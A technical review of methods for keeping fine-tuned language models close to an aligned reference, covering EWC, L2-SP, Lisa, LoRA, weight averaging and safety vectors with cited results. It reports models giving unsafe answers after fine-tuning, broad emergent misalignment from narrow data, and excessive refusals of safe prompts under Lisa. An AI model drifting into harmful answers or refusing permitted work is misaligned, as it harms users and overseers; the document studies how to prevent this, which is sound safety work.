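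In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. In one test, they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of the original alignment training. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast and lowered accuracy less. This is roughly what we would expect from the 45° row, though the result rules out only the particular directions they tried. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Safe LoRA, which projects adapter updates onto a supposedly safe subspace, improved safety for both Llama models but consistently lowered task accuracy.

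Separate strengths can also fail for a deeper reason. Even if the developer identifies both directions exactly, they may not be perpendicular. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, analyses this case for a small change in a model's internal activations, with a length of at most B. If the safety and capability directions meet at an angle α, and the capability changes by ΔC, the largest possible safety gain is

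ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Young studies how much capability a model loses in alignment training, but the same geometry also applies in reverse. If safety has to stay fixed, the largest possible capability gain is B sin α, which is all of B at 90°, 87% of it at 60° and half of it at 30°. A selective anchor can still hold the value in place at 30°, but the activations then have to move twice as far as at 90° to learn the same amount.

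Young distinguishes two sources of overlap. The first is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features end up slightly aligned. If the directions of k unrelated capabilities in a d-dimensional space are random, they span a subspace that contains, on average, a fraction k/d of the safety direction's squared length. This fraction shrinks as models get wider. The second source is the tasks themselves. Writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require modeling what the reader believes, and a larger network would not change that. If this is right, selective anchoring should get easier with scale for some skills but not others.

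The theory assumes that safety and capability correspond to straight directions in the activations, and it holds only near the starting model. Young also doesn't treat the theory's agreement with earlier experiments as evidence, since many theories with an adjustable angle would fit them. Springer and colleagues note that the sensitive directions can rotate during training. So a projection calculated once at the start may stop protecting the model unless the developer keeps updating it.

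### Bounds for fine-tuned language models

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds for two ways of protecting safety. It defines a model's safety gap as how much higher its loss on ideal safe answers is than the best possible predictor's. The capability gap is the same quantity for the task.

The first method keeps the weights within a distance ε of the reference weights θ₀. The new model then satisfies

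safety gap ≤ Lε + safety gap of the reference,

where L limits how fast the safety loss can change near θ₀. For the task, the guaranteed improvement is ‖g‖²/(2L′), where g is the slope of the task loss at θ₀ and L′ bounds its curvature. This holds only if ε is at least ‖g‖/L′, which leaves room for one ideal gradient step. For a smaller radius, the same reasoning guarantees an improvement of ε‖g‖ − L′ε²/2. When ε is small, the possible safety loss and the guaranteed learning therefore both shrink roughly in proportion to it. A single radius can't reduce one without the other, which is the problem of the shared w again.

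The second method adds safety examples and minimises the task loss plus λ times the loss on those examples. This λ is closer to m than to w, because it penalises unsafe answers instead of movement. One part of the safety gap then falls as 1/λ. The rest comes from differences between these examples and the original alignment data, and no value of λ removes it. The capability gap is at most

λ × Σ P(x) KL(safe answers to x ‖ task answers to x),

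where P(x) is the share of the safety examples that have prompt x, and the sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. If the datasets have no prompts in common, the bound on the capability gap is zero, however large λ is.

That result is too optimistic for real networks. The proof compares the trained model with one that gives the task answers on task prompts and the safe answers on all the other safety prompts. It therefore assumes that the network can do both at once and that training finds the best solution. In practice, the same weights serve both kinds of prompt, so training on one can change answers to the other.

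The experimental results match the direction of the theory's predictions. Chen and colleagues first aligned Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction set with answers from GPT-4, so "alignment" here meant matching those answers rather than refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets while penalising errors on Orca examples. The capability gap was smallest for code editing, which has little in common with Orca's prompts, and larger for Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's. Penalising the squared distance from the aligned weights instead could keep the alignment gap small, but it left a larger capability gap than penalising errors on the examples. This fits the prediction that uniform anchoring limits capability when a task requires large changes to the weights.

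### Regularisation over a sequence of tasks

Continual learning also has two goals. A model learns one task after another without access to the old data, and it should do well on the earlier tasks as well as the latest one. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) describes the choice of penalty as a balance between forgetting and intransigence (failure to learn the new task).

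The case for a separate strength in each direction is especially clear in this field. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, study linear regression with the penalty

(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the estimate after the previous task. If H is λ times the identity matrix, this is the familiar λ‖θ − θ₀‖². Other choices of H pull harder in some directions than in others.

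The best H adds up the information that the earlier tasks supplied in each direction, plus a small term for the initial guess. Ignoring that term, the shrinkage weight in each direction is

w = old information / (old information + new information).

If the old data supply 900 units in one direction and the new data supply 100, w is 0.9. In a direction with 1 old unit and 100 new ones, w is about 0.01. With this matrix penalty, the estimator's error is essentially the same as if it had all the data at once. The error with a single λ can be arbitrarily larger, even with only two tasks and two weights, if each task mainly informs a different weight. In simulations with 20 tasks whose inputs varied in different directions, the error with a single λ stayed roughly constant as tasks accumulated, while the error with the matrix penalty kept falling.

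The full matrix is impractical for a language model because it has an entry for every pair of weights. *Elastic weight consolidation*, a popular method for neural networks, approximates the matrix. Zhao and colleagues show that one version of this method matches their penalty when every task has the same number of examples.

But this theory does not solve the two-goal problem. It assumes that all tasks share exactly the same true weights, so u = 0 in the two-coordinate model. The matrix protects whatever the old data measured well, regardless of how much it matters. An important value that appeared in few alignment examples would get a weak pull, and protecting it would require multiplying its penalty by something like m.

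The same paper proves that limiting the number of training steps (early stopping) is equivalent to a matrix penalty. After k steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the shrinkage weight w in a direction with curvature c is (1 − ηc)ᵏ. After 100 steps, w is 0.37 if ηc = 0.01 and 0.99 if ηc = 0.0001. A short fine-tuning run is therefore partly anchored even without an explicit penalty, and the anchoring is weakest in the directions where the task data are most informative.

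Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, drop the assumption of identical true weights. In their main analysis, each task's true weights are drawn at random around a common average, and the loss counts every task equally. The penalty is centred on the latest estimate each time. They find that the best single λ for a sequence of T tasks grows in proportion to T/ln T. Longer sequences need a stronger pull because each new task adds its own noise and peculiarities, and a stronger pull makes each step smaller, which averages more of them out. If there is no noise and the tasks are identical, the best λ falls to zero.

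The researchers found the same growth in a small neural network that classified handwritten digits with 20% of the labels flipped. They suggest tuning λ on 10 tasks and multiplying it by 100 for a sequence of 1,000 tasks. The theory predicted the exact values less reliably than the rate of growth, mainly because the inputs were correlated.

A developer who wants to preserve an aligned model shouldn't copy this rule directly. Karpel and colleagues start from weights of zero, which there is no particular reason to preserve, and their best λ is weak enough to let the model move away from that starting point. At that strength, the starting point's contribution to the final squared error falls roughly as 1/T. The rule preserves what the tasks have in common, which won't include honesty unless the tasks reward it.

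### The assumption that the reference is right

In the two-coordinate model, any movement of the value coordinate is a loss, which assumes that the reference model has the right values. Springer and colleagues also assume an ideal reference in their main derivation, though they say weaker conditions suffice. In the bound from Chen and colleagues, the reference's own safety gap carries over in full, however small ε is. Young takes the safety direction as given and says that the theory doesn't address whether it is the right one.

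If the assumption is wrong, selective anchoring can be worse than no anchoring. Suppose the correct value is at 1 instead of 0, so the data were pushing the model toward it. Holding the value coordinate at the reference adds 4 to the loss, for a total of 4.24. Fine-tuning with no anchor gives a loss of 1.25.

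## Penalties on how far the parameters move

The simplest way to anchor a neural network is to add the squared distance from the reference weights to the training loss, as in centred ridge regression. This adds little computation and requires neither the old training data nor a second model running alongside. But the distance between weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed.

### L2-SP

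The method of Li and colleagues, L2-SP (the letters SP stand for "starting point"), minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where L is the task loss. The slope of the penalty is λ(θ − θ₀), so with learning rate η each training step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) − ηλ(θ − θ₀).

The last term moves every weight back toward its starting value by a fraction ηλ of its distance from that value. It is zero at the first step and grows as the weights move away, until it balances the gradient of the task loss.

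Ordinary weight decay penalizes θ instead of θ − θ₀, so it pulls the weights toward zero, at full strength from the first step. If a weight is 0.8 in the reference model and has no effect on the new task, it stays at 0.8 under L2-SP. Under weight decay it shrinks toward zero, and so does its contribution to the old behaviour. With LoRA, weight decay shrinks only the adapter matrices B and A, which brings the model back toward the reference. The same weight decay setting therefore anchors the model to the reference when training an adapter but pulls it away in full fine-tuning.

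In 2018, Li and colleagues took image networks trained on a large collection of either objects or scenes and fine-tuned them on smaller collections. They then restored each network's original output layer to measure how much accuracy the network had lost on its old task. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on that task was 54.7% for scenes and 76.7% for objects.

| New task | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on old task, weight decay | Points lost on old task, L2-SP |
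|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP did better on both measures, even though the researchers chose λ only for accuracy on the new task. Bias-variance theory favours anchoring when the reference is close to the truth and the data are noisy. Both conditions held here, because the new tasks resembled the old ones and had at most 100 training images per class. As the theory predicts, the gain on the object task fell from 2.0 points to 1.1 when the number of images doubled.

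### Elastic weight consolidation

L2-SP resists a change in every weight equally. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, each weight has its own penalty:

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)².

Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix,

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²],

where the average runs over old inputs x and the reference model's own answers y. To compute it, a developer samples an answer to each old input, finds the slope of its log-probability with respect to every weight, squares the slopes and averages them. Fᵢ is large if a small change in weight i would greatly change the old outputs.

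The penalty comes from sequential Bayesian updating, where the posterior from the old data becomes the prior for the new data. That posterior can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution centred on the old weights, in which a weight with a large Fᵢ has a small variance. In principle the number of old examples would determine λ, but in practice developers tune it. Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix makes the calculation feasible but leaves out how changes in different weights combine.

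The researchers tested EWC on handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled into a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task while learning the second. A uniform penalty prevented much of the forgetting but also kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, it learned both. On sequences of ten Atari games, EWC let one network learn several games, while plain training never got it to learn more than one, though ten separate networks still scored higher. A replication with the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, with slightly slower learning of new tasks.

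Li and colleagues had less success when they added Fisher weights to L2-SP. Accuracy on the new tasks did not improve, and the loss on the old task fell only slightly, from 5.3 to 4.9 points for indoor scenes. This is probably because moving from general objects to dog breeds requires much smaller changes to a network than learning a new pixel order. Separate strengths also help little in the two-coordinate model when the task needs little movement.

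### The data behind the Fisher matrix

To protect values, a developer has to compute the Fisher matrix on prompts where the model expresses them. Springer and colleagues show that, for a small change Δθ from an ideal reference, the loss of alignment is about

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F comes from the alignment prompts. A Fisher matrix computed on general web text would mostly protect the ability to predict web text. One computed on refusals would protect refusals, and honesty would need prompts that give the model a chance to lie. *Act on What You See* (2026) applies the principle to robot navigation. Its last training stage teaches a robot to slow down or stop before a collision, and the researchers compute the Fisher weights on safe scenes to preserve the social behaviour it learned earlier.

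Even with the right data, the Fisher matrix can understate how much a weight matters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one Atari game. Noise concentrated on the weights with low Fisher values did less harm than equal noise on every weight, so the values were informative. But noise restricted to directions where the Fisher matrix is zero did as much harm as the concentrated noise, when it should have done none.

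EWC may give the least protection to the values that developers have trained most firmly, because its quadratic penalty can greatly underestimate the loss of confident behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful prompt with probability p, the Fisher information with respect to the log-odds of refusing is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a model that refuses half the time but only 0.0099 for one that refuses 99% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 50%, the quadratic formula predicts an alignment loss of 0.10, while the true forward KL is 0.64.

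The results on language models are discouraging. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, the model gave unsafe answers to 44.8% of harmful requests with EWC, compared with 66.0% without it. After fine-tuning on code, EWC cut the unsafe share from 46.4% to 8.7%, but it also cut the share of coding problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%. The penalty was too weak for maths and too strong for code. A penalty on changes in the final layer's activations reduced the unsafe share to 2.7% after maths and 4.3% after code, and the model still solved 18.9% of the coding problems.

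In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used EWC as a baseline and got an even worse result. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 95% to 45%, which is worse than random guessing, while the share of harmful answers rose slightly. A badly chosen λ seems a more likely cause than the method itself.

### Proximal terms

A proximal term is a squared-distance penalty on each stage of training, often measured from wherever the previous stage ended. Lisa, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, alternates between 100 steps on safety examples and 900 steps on the user's data. In each phase the loss includes

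(ρ/2)‖θ − θ′‖²,

where θ′ is the set of weights at the end of the previous phase and ρ is the strength. Since θ′ keeps moving, the penalty limits how far the model travels in one phase but not how far it ends up from the original. The safety examples have to bring it back.

Huang and colleagues designed Lisa for fine-tuning services whose customers may upload some harmful data, and in most of their tests 10% of the training set is harmful. On film reviews, raising ρ from 0 to 10 reduced the share of harmful answers from 49.0% to 36.3%, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. With clean data, the share was about 35% with or without Lisa.

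Film reviews are an easy task, however. The researchers also removed the safety phases, which they say leaves only a pull toward the aligned starting model. With ρ = 1, accuracy on film reviews fell to 86.0%, compared with about 95% for ordinary fine-tuning. The same pull stopped the model from learning to solve maths problems. Its accuracy on them was 4.2%, no better than that of a model trained only on the safety examples, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 22.1%.

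In later tests, how much the full method reduced task performance also depended on the task and the model. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) included a task that requires new knowledge, answering patients' questions. They scored the answers with BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference answers.

| Task | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama-2-7B | 22.1 | 17.9 | Huang and colleagues |
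| Maths | Mistral-7B | 24.3 | 28.0 | Huang and colleagues |
| Maths, clean data | Llama-2-7B | 24.8 | 19.6 | Alssum and colleagues |
| Sorting questions by topic | Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 67 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Sorting questions by topic | Llama-3.1-8B | 63 | 45 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Medical answers (BLEU) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 31 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Medical answers (BLEU) | Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 21 | Zhou and colleagues |

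Lisa did make these models much safer. In the clean maths run, the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers fell from 66% to zero. Zhou and colleagues blame the proximal term for the lost performance, although Lisa also devotes some of its training to safety examples. Huang and colleagues' maths results for Llama-2 support this explanation. Alternating between the two datasets without a proximal term gave 23.0%, and adding the term lowered this to 17.9%. Mistral improved when they added it, so the term doesn't always reduce performance.

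Alssum and colleagues also measured unnecessary refusals, a kind of drift that a low rate of harmful answers can hide. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, models trained with Lisa refused between 8.5% and 23.5% of safe prompts that looked dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Short training as an anchor

In least squares, the early stopping that Zhao and colleagues analysed has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty. With infinitely small steps (gradient flow), their shrinkage weight (1 − ηc)ᵏ becomes e^(−ct), where the training time t is the number of steps times the learning rate. With the L2-SP penalty, the weight w is λ/(c + λ), which equals 1/(1 + ct) when λ = 1/t.

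| ct | w from stopping at time t | w from a penalty with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

Early stopping always has a smaller bias than the matching penalty, and comparing the formulas shows that its variance is at most 1.69 times as large. Its expected squared error is therefore at most 1.69 times the penalty's. Halving the learning rate has the same effect as halving the number of steps, so a small learning rate does not anchor the model if the developer trains for proportionally longer.

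For language models the correspondence is much looser. Most developers fine-tune them with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Weights that barely affect the task can then move about as fast as those that matter, whereas in the formula they hardly move.

The curvature also changes during training. Under the theorem of Springer and colleagues, harm early in training grows at least as fast as t⁴, where t is training time. If it grew exactly as t⁴, halving the training time would cut the harm to a sixteenth. But the collapse that Guo and colleagues observed took only 25 updates. In the runs of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, stopping after the second pass over the data would generally have produced one of the least safe versions of the model.

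*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin et al., 2023) compared several anchors while training OpenLLaMA-3B on a reward for helpful and harmless answers. Early stopping, penalties on distance from the starting weights and LoRA all reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after training gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives. The experiment measured forgetting on translation, reading and common-sense questions, so the results apply more to preserving abilities than to preserving values.

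### Does LoRA preserve safety?

The evidence conflicts. LoRA delayed the loss of safety in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, but Aliev and colleagues found it worse than full fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues compared the two on small models, with a judge that scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
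|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| General instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |

On harmless data, LoRA kept the Llama model almost as safe as before, but it made little difference to the Qwen model. On risky financial advice, LoRA was the worse choice for both models.

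*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports a more consistent benefit from using LoRA for safety training itself. Full fine-tuning for safety reduced the reasoning accuracy of reasoning models, while LoRA made them about as safe and largely preserved their reasoning. LoRA can evidently limit side effects, but here it protected a capability from safety training, which is a different problem from protecting values.

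Lowering the rank doesn't guarantee that a model stays aligned either. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes broad misalignment in a model with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest rank possible. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has only 8,192 trainable parameters. Rank limits how many independent directions an update can use, but a change in one direction can be enough to cause broad misalignment.

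### Equal distances, unequal changes

Under the formula ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, two updates of the same length can affect alignment very differently. In a network with a million weights, where alignment has a curvature of 1 along 100 directions and zero along the rest, the formula gives an average of 0.00005 for an update of length 1 in a random direction. It gives 0.5, which is 10,000 times as much, for an update of the same length that lies entirely within the 100 sensitive directions. L2-SP penalises both updates equally, so a λ strong enough to prevent the second also prevents much harmless learning.

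A distance penalty can even favour the wrong solution. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become misaligned in general. Soligo (2025) reports that, for a given size of weight change, the general solution lowers the training loss more and also changes the model's predictions on ordinary text more. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* likewise finds the general solution "more stable and more efficient". If a moderate distance penalty steers training towards the solution that reaches a low loss with the smaller weight change, it would favour broad misalignment. To get the narrow solution, Soligo instead penalised changes in the model's outputs on other subjects.

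## Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the reference weights

A developer can also fine-tune with no anchor and pull the model back afterwards. If θ₁ stands for the fine-tuned weights, the averaged model has weights

θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀).

The shrinkage weight w, which equals 1 − α, is the same for every weight in the network.

The main practical advantage is that the developer can choose α after training. Trying ten values of λ takes ten training runs. Trying ten values of α takes one run, some arithmetic and ten rounds of testing. With LoRA, the developer multiplies the product BA by α. (Multiplying B and A by α separately would scale the update by α², so an intended half would become a quarter.)

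### How averaging differs from a penalty

Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, rearrange the training step under a quadratic penalty. For L2-SP it becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ₀ − η∇L(θ).

The first two terms are an average of the current weights and the reference weights, so a penalty averages a little at every step. The method in this section averages only once, after training. With a penalty, the task gradient pushes the weights back after each small pull toward the reference where the task loss is steep, but barely opposes the pull where the loss is flat. With a single final average, no later gradient steps can correct the result.

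Unlike a single average, the penalty can also push a weight past its reference value. This happens at each step if ηλ times the weight's importance exceeds 1. When Lubana and colleagues trained a small image network with elastic weight consolidation, training became unstable once this happened to just 5 of its 1.2 million weights.

For a quadratic task loss, the difference between L2-SP and averaging can be calculated exactly. In a direction with curvature c, L2-SP keeps a fraction c/(c + λ) of the unanchored movement, while averaging keeps a fraction α in every direction. The two methods give the same weights only if the curvature is the same in every direction in which the weights moved.

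Suppose fine-tuning moves a task direction by 2 and a value direction by 1, and the task loss has curvature 9 in the task direction and 1 in the value direction. Then:

| Anchor | Task movement | Value movement | Added task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Averaging, α = 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Averaging, α = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.6 |

The penalty halves the drift with little loss on the task, because the data only weakly constrain the weights along the value direction. Halving the drift by averaging also halves the movement along the task direction.

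If the curvatures are swapped, averaging does better. The penalty with λ = 1 then keeps half of the task movement and 90% of the drift, while averaging at 0.5 keeps half of each. Averaging is therefore better when the training data push hard on a value, and the penalty is better when the drift is mostly noise. Averaging is also closer in form to James–Stein shrinkage than the penalty is, since James–Stein shrinkage also multiplies every coordinate's distance from the reference by a single factor.

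### Why the average of two networks can work at all

Averaging the weights of two linear models gives the same predictions as averaging their outputs, but this isn't always true of neural networks. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Swapping the units gives a second network with the same outputs, but each unit's input weight is 1 in one network and −1 in the other. These weights average to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x.

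Fine-tuning usually avoids this problem because it starts from the reference. The units mostly keep their roles, and if the weights move only a short way, the outputs change almost in proportion to α. Averaging needs the loss to stay low along the whole straight line between the two models, a condition researchers call linear mode connectivity. This condition typically fails for two networks trained from different random starting points, whose average does no better than guessing. It can also fail if fine-tuning moves the weights so far that the loss rises between the two models.

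The trade-off is quite favourable when the task loss and the value loss are both quadratic along the line between the two models, with the task loss lowest at the fine-tuned model and the value loss lowest at the reference. The averaged model then has α² of the value damage and keeps 1 − (1 − α)² of the task improvement, whatever the curvatures. At α = 0.5 that is 25% of the damage and 75% of the improvement, and at α = 0.7 it is 49% and 91%. In the example above, averaging added 4.6 to the task loss, a quarter of the 18.5 by which fine-tuning had reduced it.

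Rates of harmful answers behave less regularly than quadratic losses. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a prompt change in proportion to α. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 50%, averaging with α = 0.5 raises it to 91%, but if fine-tuning lowers it to 1%, the same average raises it only to 50%. Averaging should therefore repair mild drift much better than severe drift.

### WiSE-FT

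Weight averaging is an old technique in optimisation. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) adapted it to anchor a fine-tuned model and called the method WiSE-FT. They worked mainly with CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures from the web. CLIP can sort pictures into categories it wasn't specifically trained on by comparing each picture with possible captions. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made it better at ImageNet but worse at recognising the same objects in sketches, sculptures and unusual settings.

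| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both of the models it came from on both measures. On all six test sets, accuracy at every α was on or above the straight line between the two models' accuracies. A developer could reach that line by choosing one of the two models at random for each picture, so any accuracy above it is a gain from combining the weights.

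Wortsman and colleagues also tried to get the same results by changing the learning rate, the length of training and the strength of an L2 pull toward the original weights. None of these matched the curve they got by varying α, though another form of weight averaging, a running average of the weights during training, did. In one comparison, two learning rates gave accuracies 0.3 points apart on ImageNet, the new task, but as much as 8 points apart on the shifted sets, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet would hardly have noticed the difference.

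The researchers recommend α = 0.5 when nothing better is known. That advice comes from image classification, where the old and new abilities are nearly the same. An aligned model's values may have much less in common with a new task.

### Averaging and the alignment tax

The loss of earlier abilities during alignment training is often called the alignment tax. Lin and colleagues measured it in OpenLLaMA-3B and found that averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and earlier abilities than nearly every other anchor. They taught the model to follow instructions, then trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In their main version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on the best one. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at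 first and then declined.

Varying the strength of each anchor gives a curve of reward against retained ability. The researchers also tested a penalty on changes in the output probabilities, a moving average of the weights, and mixing in text from the original training data. Even with up to four times as much original text as RLHF data, mixing did worse than averaging the fine-tuned and reference weights on two of the three kinds of test, probably because the sample covered only about 0.01% of the original text.

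The best α differed between layers. Lin and colleagues divided the network's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the older abilities. They argue that early layers compute basic features of language that all the tasks use. Two models with somewhat different versions of these features are less likely to fail on the same examples, so combining them helps both tasks.

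They then gave each of the three blocks its own α, choosing the values that maximised the reward for a given mean α. This improved on a single α. With six or nine blocks the gain was slightly smaller, apparently because the extra freedom led to overfitting the reward. They recommend a mean α of 0.2, which in their formula keeps only a fifth of the RLHF update. This setting raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model, against GPT-4's answers from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9.

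The anchor here is the model before RLHF, and averaging preserves that model's capabilities. Helpfulness and harmlessness are the new task, so averaging shrinks the update that teaches them. This result is therefore not evidence that averaging preserves values. It would take a separate test to show whether averaging protects values when the anchor is an aligned model and the new task is, say, medical knowledge.

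### Averaging with an aligned starting point

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, ran that test for harmful answers. They fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA on harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, coding and software tool use. They then averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model, trying values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. For the main comparison, they picked the α that did best on held-out examples of the task, ignoring safety.

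The table gives six of their twelve combinations, chosen because fine-tuning had clearly raised the rate of harmful answers in each. The task scores are percentages of correct answers, except for medical advice, which is scored from 0 to 100 on similarity to a doctor's reply.

| Model and task | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, averaged | Harmful answers, aligned | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, averaged |
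|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 65.9 | 67.0 | 9.1% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 57.5 | 57.2 | 9.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, code | 52.6 | 53.0 | 0.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% |

Averaging reduced harmful answers in ten of the twelve combinations, and the two exceptions were on tool use, where fine-tuning had done little damage. It also raised the task score in nine of the twelve. Bias-variance theory predicts this small improvement when the weights are pulled modestly toward a good reference. Averaging also restored most of the Llama model's lost ability to follow precise instructions about format and length.

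In most of the rows above, though, a third or more of the added harm remained after averaging. This isn't surprising, because α was chosen on task performance alone, which in theory tends to make the anchoring too weak to protect values.

The results for Llama on medical advice show that the task score is a poor measure of safety. Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, which moves between the two models along an arc instead of a straight line. Two models this close together should give almost the same average either way. Yet SLERP left 24.3% harmful answers and linear averaging left 4.1%, with task scores of 57.9 and 57.4. Most likely, the task examples favoured a different α for each method. If so, two values of α that differed by half a point in task score differed sixfold in harm, which is a strong reason to include safety in the held-out tests.

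Weight decay, the other anchor in the comparison, did poorly. On reasoning, the Llama model trained with it gave harmful answers 30.7% of the time, more than with no anchor. But this was a weak test of anchoring, because at the learning rate used, 500 steps of even the strongest decay tried would shrink each adapter matrix by at most 2.5%.

These experiments tested direct harmful requests after short LoRA runs on models of up to 9 billion parameters. They did not test honesty, power-seeking or political opinions. I expect averaging would help with those too if fine-tuning changed them only slightly, but that is a guess from the geometry.

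### Adding a scaled safety vector

Averaging subtracts part of the whole fine-tuning update, the useful part included. Several newer methods leave that update alone and add a separate correction:

θ = θ₁ + kδ, where δ = θ_safe − θ_unsafe.

Here θ_safe is an aligned model, θ_unsafe is a copy that researchers have deliberately made unsafe, and their difference δ is called a safety vector. If δ pointed exactly along the value direction, a suitable k would cancel the drift without hurting task performance, but in practice δ also contains changes unrelated to safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) instead averages in a safe model only at the layers whose safety has degraded.

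In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) set k so that the correction is 10% as long as the fine-tuning update, then reduce the correction further in layers where it overlaps with the update. They tested three public models built on Llama-3-8B. RESTA, an earlier method, adds a safety vector without adjusting for overlap. The EnchTable figures are for a version that changes only the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

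| Model | Unsafe, fine-tuned | Unsafe, RESTA | Unsafe, EnchTable | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, RESTA | Task score, EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Maths | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Medical | about 10% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |

RESTA made the medical model less safe and lowered its accuracy by 12 points, so adding a safety vector doesn't always make a model safer. EnchTable did much better, but it was less effective on a Mistral model, where the share of unsafe answers fell from 64.8% to 15.0%. Its scale also has to be chosen carefully. On the code model, unsafe answers became rarer as the relative length rose to about 12%, then became more common again, while the coding score fell throughout.

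Zhou and colleagues instead filter δ with a method called LSSF, which keeps only the part in a small set of directions important for the aligned model's refusals, then strengthens the main directions. They mixed harmful examples into otherwise ordinary task data, so their models had drifted further than most models do by accident.

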